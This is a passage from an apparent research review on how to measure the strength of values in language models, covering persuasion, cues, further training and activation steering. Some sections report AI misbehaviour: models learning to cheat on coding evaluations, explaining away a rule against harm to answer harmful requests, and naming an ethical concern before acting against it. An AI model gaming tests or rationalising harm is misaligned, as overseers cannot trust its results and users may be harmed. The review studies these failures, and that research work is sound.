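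Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that values and attitudes resist change in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that they assigned Gemini its first answers, some of which it would not have given itself. If Gemini would say that it values green energy when no answer is assigned, then an assigned "no" goes against its own leaning, and a modest majority is enough to switch it back to "yes". Developers often train chatbots to deny having feelings, which could explain why Gemini so strongly resisted changing from "no" to "yes" on questions about feelings. Asking each question once without an assigned answer would test this explanation.

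Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did measure the models' own answers first, but they tested word choice, not values. They asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill in a missing word in ten sentences. They then posed multiple-choice versions 100 times without showing other answers and 100 times after listing identical answers from one, two, five or ten other participants.

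Ten participants increased how often the models chose the group's word by 49 percentage points when the models had already written that word fairly often unprompted. The increase was 30 points for a close synonym the models had never written, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Resistance therefore depends on the alternative as well as on the answer being challenged. For example, a model might keep preferring honesty to cruelty under any pressure but quickly give up honesty for tact.

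### Did more certain answers hold out better?

People who are more certain of a judgment are somewhat less likely to revise it. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge everyday disputes. They showed most participants how divided or how certain other people were, but gave them no arguments. The odds of changing their verdict or becoming less sure of it were 46% lower for the most confident participants than for the least confident.

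The evidence from models is mixed. Wang and Koch measured certainty as the initial probability of a model's most probable answer. They couldn't test Qwen-3.7-Max because it gave nearly all its top answers a probability of about 1. In the first experiment, greater certainty reduced the target answer's gain in probability in only one of the other seven models, DeepSeek-V3.2.

Certainty predicted resistance to planted answers in four of the seven models. Raising certainty from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the odds of adopting the planted position by about 30% in GPT-5.4 and 65% in DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of this effect comes from how adoption was defined. A planted answer counted as adopted once it overtook the original favourite, and a favourite that starts at 0.9 has to drop further before it is overtaken. Certainty and resistance therefore partly measure the same thing, and shouldn't count as two independent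 signs of strength.

The experiment with three peers is easy to misread. In GPT-4o, the coefficient of initial certainty on ΔP(initial) was −0.988, as if certain answers were the ones that crumbled. But ΔP(initial) contains the initial probability. If I is the initial probability, F is the final one, and a stands for everything else in the regression, then

F − I = a − 0.988 I

F = a + 0.012 I

With the same peers and the same extremity, GPT-4o answers that started at 0.5 and 0.9 would end only about 0.005 apart, so the model's initial certainty barely predicted where its answer would end up. For DeepSeek-V3.2, where the coefficient was −0.725, the answers would end 0.11 apart.

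Extremity predicted resistance to counter-argument better than certainty did. In six of the seven models, answers further from the midpoint kept more of their probability when certainty was held constant. A test of whether resistance predicts behaviour would therefore also need to control for extremity.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't measure certainty. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou didn't test whether certainty predicts resistance to other participants' answers, but their results include cases where it didn't. When GPT-6 Sol saw no other answers, it chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" to describe a view in every trial. After two participants had chosen "spectacular", it chose that word 99% of the time. It was just as consistent in calling a gallery "empty" rather than "bare", but it kept that answer even after ten participants had chosen "bare".

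One difference is that GPT-6 Sol had written "spectacular" in at least 5% of its open answers, but had never written "bare". Open answers may therefore reveal a weakness that a forced choice hides. Consistency also didn't guarantee resistance in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), where models playing human characters gave fairly consistent answers over nine repetitions, but conversation could still change their answers.

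### Does resistance predict action?

Resistance to counter-argument measures attitude strength only if models rarely argue one way and act another. For example, a model could defend animal welfare through ten rounds of debate and then book tickets to a bullfight. It could also politely concede that honesty is overrated but keep telling users about mistakes in their business plans.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) measured both stated positions and behaviour. Pairs of models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the debates, both models argued their side. In the persuasion condition reported here, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind by supplying information. The researchers measured position and behaviour before and after these conversations. They asked the model for its position,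 and then either asked what it would do or gave it a task in which its choice of software tool implied a position. The table shows how often stated positions and behaviour changed.

| Model | Words, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Words, after persuasion | Behaviour, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
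| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions were far more resistant to persuasion than GPT-5's, but the two models changed their behaviour about equally often, with no statistically significant difference. The gap between Claude's stated positions and its behaviour was even larger when the persuader cited the support of high-status people, which is closer to pressure than to reasons. Claude then changed 15.1% of its stated positions and 43.9% of its behaviour.

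In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept shifting as the conversation went on. A short test of resistance to persuasion could therefore miss much of the effect on behaviour.

The totals don't show whether a model changed its words and its behaviour on the same questions. Some items in the behaviour measure only asked what the model would do, so the measure partly records another kind of statement. The debate also stayed in the context throughout, so the experiment didn't test behaviour in a separate conversation. Researchers could test this with Wang and Koch's dilemmas. They could match answers that survived three opponents with equally extreme answers that didn't, then use new conversations to give the model tasks that involve the same conflicts.

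In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that are easier to persuade also change their behaviour more. They measured how often an agent switched sides on a controversial topic and kept its new position through eight unrelated questions. In other trials, agents read persuasive or neutral text and then did a coding or web research task unrelated to the topic. The main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, with various personalities.

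Agents spent 56% longer on web research after reading persuasive text than after reading neutral text. But agents that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change their behaviour more on any measure, and web activity increased whether or not the agent had changed its mind. Agents that read neither text behaved more like those that read the persuasive text than those that read the neutral one, so the neutral text may have caused much of the difference.

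The persuasion scores were also poor measures of whether a model yielded to argument. GPT-4.1-nano made a lasting switch in 52% of trials even when the researchers used no persuasion tactic, compared with 63–69% when they used one. The study couldn't show whether agents acted on their new positions, because the tasks were unrelated to those positions. For example, an agent persuaded that individuals should protect their own privacy online has no obvious reason to change how it researches ways to quit smoking.

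## Reminders and spontaneous mention: a counterpart of accessibility

A counter-argument tests a value that someone has already brought up. In most tasks nobody mentions the value, and the model has to notice that it is relevant. Fazio used response times to measure accessibility in people, but they reveal little about a language model. Researchers can instead record how often the model raises a value the prompt doesn't mention, how early it does so, and how strong a cue it needs.

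### Frequency, order and cues

The simplest measure is the share of relevant situations in which the model brings up the value. If a model mentions animal welfare in 30 of 1,000 conversations, and 40 of the 1,000 involved animals, the rate is 3% of all conversations but 75% of the relevant ones. Someone other than the model has to decide which conversations count as relevant.

Nair and Wang measured how early a value appears by dividing the position of the first argument that expressed it by the number of arguments. A value that first appears in the second of ten arguments scores 0.2. They averaged only over answers that contained the value, so a value that appears in only two of 100 answers, but comes first in both, ranks above one that comes third in 80 of them. The order is also partly a self-report, because they requested the preferred arguments first.

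The third measure is the weakest cue that changes what the model does. A researcher might start with a plain request, then mention ethics in general, then name animal welfare. But strong cues are hard to distinguish from instructions, and a model that protects animals when told to may only be following the instruction.

The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for response time. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors through a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. At the same "medium" reasoning setting, models wrote from 2 to 1,720 tokens per decision. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the most and drove over 2.4% of the animals it met, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,029 tokens and drove over 38.7%.

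The measure also fails when we compare settings within one model. Claude Opus 4.8 drove over 0.6% of animals whether it wrote about 41,000 tokens in total or 103,000. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 20.3% at its lowest setting and 10.2% at its highest, so longer reasoning went with a stronger effect of the value. If length worked like human response time, we would expect longer reasoning to go with a weaker effect.

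### Values in ordinary conversations

The largest study of values in real use is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values the assistant had expressed, in one to four words each.

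The list included both values the assistant stated and values it showed through its choices. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as "personal agency". The method found 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four per conversation.

Users did not explicitly state any values in 54.9% of the conversations. The published figures can be used to calculate how often Claude expressed its most common values in these conversations and in the rest.

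| Value Claude expressed | All conversations | User stated no value | User stated some value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 28% | 18% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 21% | 25% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 19% | 15% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 17% | 16% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 18% | 10% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3% | 9% |

Claude expressed authenticity almost three times as often when the user had stated some value, so authenticity may depend more on a cue than thoroughness does. But users who stated a value probably also wanted different things from users who didn't. Those who stated authenticity were most often asking for marketing copy, fiction or career materials. A topic can also suggest a value that the user never states, and the analysis doesn't record whether Claude or the user raised a value first.

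Claude can be thorough without mentioning thoroughness, so most of the values in the table are not spontaneous mentions. In a second analysis, Huang, Durmus and colleagues counted only values Claude stated explicitly, leaving out routine politeness and professionalism. Ethical and intellectual values were much more prominent in this count, including intellectual honesty (2.6%), harm prevention (0.9%) and epistemic humility (0.8%). Claude stated values more often when it was resisting or redirecting what a user wanted. It may therefore rarely state a value because users rarely challenge it, rather than because the value is hard to bring to mind.

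Human reviewers accepted the extracted values in 98.8% of the 80 conversations they checked, but they were checking the model's lists rather than making their own. They also found it hard to separate Claude's values from those of the text it was writing. For example, if a user asks for a prayer, it is unclear whether "religious devotion" should count as Claude's value. The main analysis combines what Claude said with what it did, so it can't show whether Claude is more likely to act on a value it mentions.

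### How strong a cue a model needs

Experiments with agents can vary the cue and measure behaviour directly. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, the models booked for a neutral company in one condition and, in another, for a company whose brand favoured trips that were good for "the people, animals, and places" they touched. The branding raised the share of choices that avoided animal exploitation by 17 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65% to 94%. GPT-5.5 started at 19% and was among three models that gained at least 69 points, while GPT-4.1 reached only 54%.

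Without the cue, results depended heavily on the activity. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they avoided an activity more often when welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about it (rank correlation 0.58). This resembles Powell and Fazio's finding that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more accessible, since a model may have often read about dolphins and welfare together. But the researchers couldn't inspect the training data, and 13 scenarios is a small sample. If this explanation is right, accessibility is a property of the link between a value and a particular activity, and a single score for "animal welfare" would hide most of the variation.

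The tractor experiment tested cues of several strengths. In the neutral version, the instructions said that the team would be scored on its harvest and teamwork. The six reasoning models with comparable results ran over between 85% and 100% of the animals they met. A second version added a score for morality, without defining it or mentioning animals. Five of the six models then ran over fewer than 6% of the animals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran over 38.7%. The next table shows the rates for two Claude models, which the researchers also tested with stronger cues.

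| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for harvest and teamwork | 98.4% | 99%, with reasoning effectively off |
| Score for morality added | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Morality score, and told that this is an evaluation | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Morality score, and a score for treatment of animals | 0.4% | 0.6% |

These cues were also incentives, so the models may have been trying to score well. In the transcripts that Brazilek and colleagues quote, the models' reasoning starts with the morality score and then turns to the animal, for instance by considering what a moral agent would do. The cue could also make models more cautious in general. GPT-5.6 Sol flattened 99% of hay bales without the morality score and 1% with it, although hitting one did no damage according to the instructions. A reminder that mentioned animals without scoring their treatment would test accessibility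 better.

The same cue's effect varied widely with context. With its reasoning turned off, Haiku ran over 94.3% of animals despite the morality score. The score also had no clear effect on how much corn models took from a neighbour's field. One possible reason is that the game paused for a decision about each animal, but listed the neighbour's corn as just another destination.

Other instructions could also weaken the cue. Four bullet points about how the tractor worked, with no mention of animals, raised the rate from about 3% to 18% in Sonnet and from about 4% to 39% in Gemini. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect.

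### Reminding a model of its own values

If models fail to act on their values because the values don't come to mind, reminding them should help. Mahajan and colleagues tried a very direct reminder, putting each model's own stated ranking of sixteen values in its system prompt, with definitions and an instruction to follow the ranking strictly. They told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher.

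The match between the stated ranking and the model's choices improved modestly in a few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but got worse in many others, including consistently in the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues compare this with Liu and colleagues' *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), where system prompts improved alignment by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six. Long lists may be harder to apply, but these comparisons also changed which values were on the list, so they can't isolate the effect of its length.

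The scoring may also have limited how much agreement could improve. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness first and creativity last, and one action in a dilemma expresses both. If the model chooses that action because it is truthful, the scoring also credits creativity with a win. Even a model that always followed its stated ranking might therefore not reproduce that ranking in its scores. This doesn't explain why agreement fell, though. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the list may have interfered with the models' decisions.

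A reminder should matter less in a dilemma than in a booking, because a dilemma already states the conflict. To test how much extra information changes such choices, Nair and Wang gave models everyday dilemmas with and without a list of the values behind each action. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences generally made their choices more consistent between the two versions, except in Llama 3 8B. Larger models were also usually more consistent.

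*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) spelled out the consequences of each action instead. In three models, 84% to 88% of decisions on about 100 dilemmas stayed the same.

A model might make the same choice with and without a reminder because it had already considered the values, or because it ignored the reminder. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the choices that did change moved towards the values the model rates highest.

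### Mention without influence, and influence without mention

The best evidence that mentioning a value can affect behaviour comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Models judged what a person in a difficult situation should do and, in a separate conversation, acted as that person. In one scenario, a hospital administrator could save her job by falsifying waiting times. OLMo-3 7B took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of a selected set of scenarios.

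Reblitz-Richardson then had the model write about the situation before acting. When it reasoned about what was at stake, the probability of the wrong action was 7.7 percentage points lower than when it restated the facts within the same length limit. Adding one sentence that named the norm, such as honesty, to the restatement lowered the probability by 2.5 points, about a third as much (plausible range 18% to 64%). The model did not write that sentence itself, so the result shows that a mention can influence behaviour but does not show that models act on the values they raise spontaneously.

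Models can also raise a moral concern and then act against it. In the tractor experiment, Gemini cited morality in its reasoning in 18% of the cases when it drove over an animal. In the neutral version, DeepSeek considered whether it was supposed to avoid a pig, noted that the instructions set no penalty, and drove over it. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier agent tests in which leading models acknowledged an ethical violation in their reasoning and went ahead anyway.

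Noticing a concern and giving it weight may be separate abilities. The booking and tractor experiments had four models in common. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the four at avoiding animal exploitation in the booking experiment, where nothing drew attention to it, but the worst at sparing animals in the tractor game, where the prompts mentioned each one. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the tasks differ in other ways.

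More thought doesn't necessarily favour the value an observer would expect, either. Reblitz-Richardson wrote scenarios in which obeying an approval rule would let an absent person come to harm. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 54% of the scenarios when it answered without reasoning, but in only 25% when it reasoned first.

To test the moderation claim, a researcher would choose many values and measure how often one model mentions each unprompted in one set of tasks. The researcher would then use different tasks to test whether the model's stated ratings predict its behaviour better for the values it mentions more often. These tasks would need new conversations, since a recent self-report can act as a reminder. Both sets of tasks would have to make each value relevant about equally often.

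Such a test would still miss values that affect behaviour without appearing in what the model writes. Betley and colleagues found that when users asked models to pick at random, undisclosed preferences biased the picks. In the tractor experiment, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farm's property, but the models' messages to their crews did not explain the difference.

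## Training experiments: does a value that survives further training guide behaviour?

Further training changes a model's weights, so it is a harder test of a value than reminders, arguments or repeated questions. In people, stable attitudes predict behaviour better than unstable ones. If the same is true of models, the values that survive further training should also be the ones that models act on.

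A typical experiment has four steps. Researchers first instil a value, for example by training a model on invented documents about an AI that holds it. They then measure what the model says about the value and how it behaves. Next, they train the model on something else or reward it for acting against the value. Finally, they repeat both measurements. They also need a control model that skips the first step but gets the same later training, because that training could change the results by itself.

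### A persistence ratio

A simple measure of persistence is the effect that remains divided by the effect that the researchers instilled. If T is the score of the model that learned the value and U is the score of the control, the ratio is

R = (T_after − U_after) / (T_before − U_before)

A ratio of 1 means that later training removed none of the effect, and 0 means that it removed all of it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how models behaved when assigning crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. Some models were first trained on documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter, which gives each job to a qualified crew that has had little work, whatever its price. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples. In one set of examples, the crew favoured by the charter was always the cheapest. In another, 164 examples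 (2%) showed the model choosing a cheaper crew against the charter.

The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the charter and the price conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after the agreeing examples and 13% after the conflicting ones. The controls followed it 37% and 5% of the time:

R = (13 − 5) / (90 − 37) = 0.15

To measure words, Baines and colleagues asked the two charter-trained versions of the model what the rules were, how they would choose a crew, and whether they would put rules before profit. One question described a supplier who was owed the next order under a fairness policy, and a cheaper rival. Both versions gave nearly the same answers. The researchers didn't put these questions to a control, but suppose that each version sided with the rule 80% of the time and a control would do so 50% of the time:

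R = (80 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1

Any other figures would give the same ratio, as long as the two versions matched and the conflicting examples didn't change the control's answers.

This is the clearest evidence that a value can fade from a model's words and its behaviour at different rates. But it comes from comparing two versions of one model trained on different examples, rather than one model before and after further training. The conflicting examples were also just crew assignments in the same format as the behaviour test, with no discussion of rules or profit. Training on conversations that praised profit might have changed the model's words more than its choices.

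Baines and colleagues ran the experiment on other models. They also ran it in reverse, using documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, followed by a few examples that favoured the charter. Their percentages give the following ratios for behaviour.

| Model | Motive instilled | Followed it after agreeing examples (control) | Followed it after 2% conflicting examples (control) | Persistence ratio |
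|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) | −0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 92% (55%) | 46% (9%) | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Profit | 84% (47%) | 17% (11%) | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Profit | 81% (69%) | 26% (28%) | −0.17 |

GLM-4.5-Air's profit-seeking fell by half, or 46 points, after further training. The control's fell by the same number of points, so the whole effect of the documents remained. Each figure comes from a single training run, and no other model showed this resistance to further training.

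The ratio also depends on the scale. In log-odds, GLM-4.5-Air's lead over its control in following the charter fell from 2.73 to 1.04, which gives a ratio of 0.38 instead of 0.15. Even on this scale, its behaviour decayed far more than its statements did.

### Compassion after training on helpfulness or code

After teaching a model a value, developers usually train it on something else, and rarely set out to contradict that value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of this later training matters. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then trained copies of it on either helpful answers or code. Some copies learned by imitating 5,000 examples. Others learned from 1,500 prompts by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

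The table shows each model's compassion score on 30 English questions, as judged by another AI model.

| Further training | By imitation | By reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Code | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Compassion survived further training on code when the model learned by imitation. Its compassion score rose slightly, which could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning on code halved the score. Under both methods, training on helpfulness left the score lower than training on code did. The two reinforcement-learning runs also used different scoring models, so the training subject may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

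Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpful answers and compassionate ones draw on the same internal representations, so that learning one overwrites the other, while code draws on different ones. They didn't examine the representations. They also didn't train on a third subject, such as mathematics, which could have shown whether training on code is unusually safe or training for helpfulness is unusually harmful.

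A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness data made the model worse in general. After the model was trained to imitate that data, its score on control questions, which test whether it can tell what deserves moral concern, fell from 56% to 22%, and two of the 20 replies that the researchers inspected were garbled. Its score on a broader test of moral reasoning in English also fell, from 58.0% to 46.4%. Training on code raised both scores, to 78% and 71.9%.

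The study has no score for Llama without the compassion training, so we can't calculate a persistence ratio. If that model scored 20% both with and without helpfulness training, the ratio for imitation would be (35.7 − 20) / (60.2 − 20) = 0.39. If it scored 35% in both cases, the ratio would be 0.03.

The study also does not compare what the models say with what they do. Most of its questions are requests for help with a situation, so the score measures the advice a model gives. When a farmer asked how to manage wild horses, both models listed culling first. The model trained on helpfulness also discussed fences and costs, while the one trained on code raised the ethical difficulties and mentioned fertility control. Seawell and colleagues considered the model too small to test as an agent.

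### Rewards for breaking the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded models for acting against what they had learned. The researchers first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a document describing how a model should behave. Its five rules were to be honest, avoid harm, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two are useful for measurement because the original model rarely showed either preference.

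The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded misbehaviour. One version rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Another used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. For comparison, some models had similar training without these rewards. The table shows how the constitution-trained models changed.

| Measure | After constitution training | After later training |
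|---|---|---|
| Said: chose a listed cheese | Almost always | 90.0–99.7% after training without rewards for harm; 46.4% and 99.7% in two runs that rewarded cheating |
| Said: chose an American company | Almost always | 18.8–89.0% after training without rewards for harm; 59.5% and 77.0% after ordinary bug-fixing |
| Did: answered harmful requests posed as maths | At most 1.4% | 85–91% after 120 steps of rewards for harm |
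| Did: cheated on impossible coding tasks | Rarely | 13% and 52% after rewards for cheating |

The ranges for training without rewards for harm include models that had completed only part of their constitution training, so some began with a weaker preference for America. The other figures show that this preference could weaken without any opposing reward. If the model that fell to 59.5% began at 98%, and the original model would have stayed at 10%, the persistence ratio is (59.5 − 10) / (98 − 10) = 0.56.

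The top two rows and the bottom two concern different rules, so comparing them can't show whether words or behaviour decayed faster. The models' written reasoning is more informative because it concerns the rule they were breaking. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers after the same rewards. The constitution-trained models therefore still wrote about the rule against harm after it had lost most of its influence on their behaviour. Putting the constitution back into the instructions reduced harmful answers in all 12 models tested, but most of the increase in harmful answers remained.

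The constitution slowed the decline. After 60 training steps, the constitution-trained models answered 60% of the harmful requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps, the original model had reached 92% and the gap had almost closed. Measured in percentage points, the persistence ratio at 60 steps would be more than 3, because the original model answered only 8.1% of these requests at the start, which left little room for improvement. Measured in log-odds, the ratio is about 0.6 at 60 steps and 0.25 at 120.

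Even that partial survival may have little to do with the value. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and it answered 58.7% of the requests after 60 steps. Training on a constitution seems to have made the model slower to learn this behaviour whether or not the constitution included the rule.

### Do reasons make a rule last longer?

The constitution came in three versions. One stated only the rules. Another stated that the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. In that version, for example, the model should avoid harm because the world must be able to trust American AI.

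The models learned these reasons as well as the rules. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen a cheese or a company, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution and the value-based model cited benefits to America. In people, believing that an attitude rests on their values made the attitude feel clearer and was associated with stronger intentions to act, so we might expect the value-based rules to last longest.

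After 60 steps of rewards for harm, the average rate of harmful answers was between 55.0% and 64.3% for all three versions, and the models explained their rules away about equally often. The assigned rules held up better in one variant of the training, where a judge still rewarded the model for following its constitution on ordinarily worded requests. In that variant, the rate of harmful answers reached 25–31% with the assigned rules, compared with 53–65% with the value-based rules and 45–58% with the bare ones. The assigned rules didn't have this advantage in the other conditions.

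The cheating figures were 13% for the value-based rules and 52% for the assigned rules. Khursheed and colleagues don't treat this difference as real, because results varied too much between repeated runs. Each constitution also had only one initial training run.

The cheese results also cast doubt on whether the stated reasons influenced the preferences. If the value-based model liked cheddar because it favoured America, the two preferences should have weakened together. Across the models, the preference for America often weakened while the cheese preferences mostly survived, and no version of the constitution consistently protected its preferences better than the others.

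### Surviving an instruction to drop the character

Researchers can also test a trained trait by prompting the model to abandon it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used either training or a system prompt to give three small models eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They then told the models to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. This instruction often overrode the system prompt, and a classifier identified the character from the replies more often when it came from training.

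In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual neutral style, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score could range from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it identified every character correctly. It scored 0.66 to 0.84 on models that had learned only by copying a stronger model acting the part, and 0.86 to 0.95 on models that had also trained on their own reflections about their character.

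These tests don't change the weights, so they measure something closer to resistance to argument within a conversation than to persistence. They check whether a few words can suppress a trait that is still fully present in the network. Later training could weaken a character that no instruction can dislodge, or leave intact one that the model drops whenever a user asks.

The classifier may also have relied mostly on style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the ordinary Llama model refused, and so did its sarcastic, poetic and caring versions, each in its own style. If a model stays sarcastic after being told to stop, that isn't evidence that it would keep a value after a similar instruction.

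### Why trained values last

Some evidence suggests that a lasting value is deeply learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that activation patterns for character traits, which form early in pretraining, can still steer the finished model. But more training on a value doesn't reliably protect it. When Baines and colleagues increased GLM-4.5-Air's charter training from 190 million tokens to a billion, the share of choices that followed the charter after conflicting examples rose only from 13% to 17%.

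Often the later training data is unrelated to the value. Harmful maths problems and coding tasks, for example, don't teach a model anything about cheese. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this may explain why trained character survived reinforcement learning in some earlier studies, which didn't reward the opposite behaviour. A value could survive many such tests and still disappear after training on a few relevant examples.

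The later training may also have been too short. A researcher who rewarded harmful answers for 60 steps would find that the constitution gave some protection, but after 120 steps would find almost none. But the charter's collapse after 164 conflicting examples shows that the content of the training matters more than the number of steps.

A value can also appear to weaken during training when it hasn't. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on harmless code reduced the stability of repeated questionnaire answers by 60% on average. Most of the answers that varied differed by only one point on the scale, so the models' positions had become noisier without necessarily changing. Researchers who compare one answer before training with one after could mistake this noise for a lost value.

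*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits mostly persisted or decayed when models were repeatedly trained on synthetic data. The main exception was continual training on preferred and rejected answers, which could amplify a trait. A ratio well above 1 is therefore more likely to reflect a problem with the scale or the control than a value that has grown stronger.

### Did the lasting values already guide behaviour?

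None of these studies tested whether persistence predicts which values a model was acting on before the second round of training. That would require instilling many values in one model, measuring its statements and behaviour on each, and then training it on material that bears equally on all of them. If persistence indicates strength, then before the second round the model's statements should have predicted its behaviour better for the values that later survived.

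Khursheed and colleagues' study used only five rules, too few to answer this question, and didn't measure words and behaviour separately for each rule. One result suggests that values that are harder to instil are also easier to lose. Partway through its constitution training, the model without the harm rule chose the listed cheese 97.8% of the time but the American company only 69.2%. Both figures were above 98% by the end, but in the other models it was usually the preference for America that eroded.

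The results on cheating come closest to connecting a value's persistence with its earlier effect on behaviour. Before the training that rewarded cheating, the constitution-trained models cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, but about as often on one set of impossible software repairs. After that training, they still cheated only about half as often as the original model on the writing tasks, but they had learned to cheat on the repairs. The rule against cheating therefore lasted on the tasks where it had already guided behaviour, though this may be only because the later training consisted entirely of coding.

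## Internal evidence: how strongly a value is represented and whether it is used

Researchers with access to a model's activations can study what role a value plays while the model answers, whereas retraining the model only shows how long the value lasts. They look for the value in the activations, then change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. A value can be found in the activations even when changing them doesn't change the behaviour.

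### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which we can treat as a vector h. To look for honesty, a researcher records the activations for texts that express honesty and texts that don't, and finds a direction that separates them. The simplest is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h with honesty) − mean(h without honesty)

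Another option is a *linear probe*, which learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts something, such as how much the model favours a task:

score = w · h + b

The difference between the scores of two options is the *margin*. The *projection* measures how far an activation extends along a direction, where ‖v‖ is the length of v:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

In *steering*, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

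h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α is the dose, and a negative dose pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Subtracting the part of h that lies along v removes that direction from the activation. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the projection of h onto v is 3. Steering with a dose of 2 gives (5, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4).

### Decodable, large and influential

A value could be strongly represented in three senses. It could be easy to decode, meaning a probe detects it accurately in new text. The model's activation could have a large projection onto the value's direction. Or steering along that direction could have a large effect on behaviour. A value can be strong in one sense and weak in another, as in a hypothetical model whose activation has only two numbers.

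| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Average in text about honesty | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average in other text | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation within each kind of text | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it is higher in a random honesty text than in a random other text | Almost 100% | 61% |
| Change in log-odds of an honest action when it rises by 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first number is large and identifies honesty almost perfectly, but the model doesn't use it to choose an action. The second identifies honesty poorly, yet raising it by 1 can increase the probability of an honest action from 0.50 to 0.88. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same relationship in real models. At moderate doses, the log-odds of a preference change in proportion to the dose and to how closely the steering direction aligns with the direction the preference depends on. If the two directions are at right angles,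 steering has no effect. At large doses, the relationship no longer holds.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this gap in three models from different developers, using layers a little under halfway through each network. The best probes for whether an answer was true ranked a true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time. But steering along a probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, which was a worse detector. The researchers chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. A probe gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot among true answers, because that variation hides the signal, but the model's choice may still depend on those dimensions.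 For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages.

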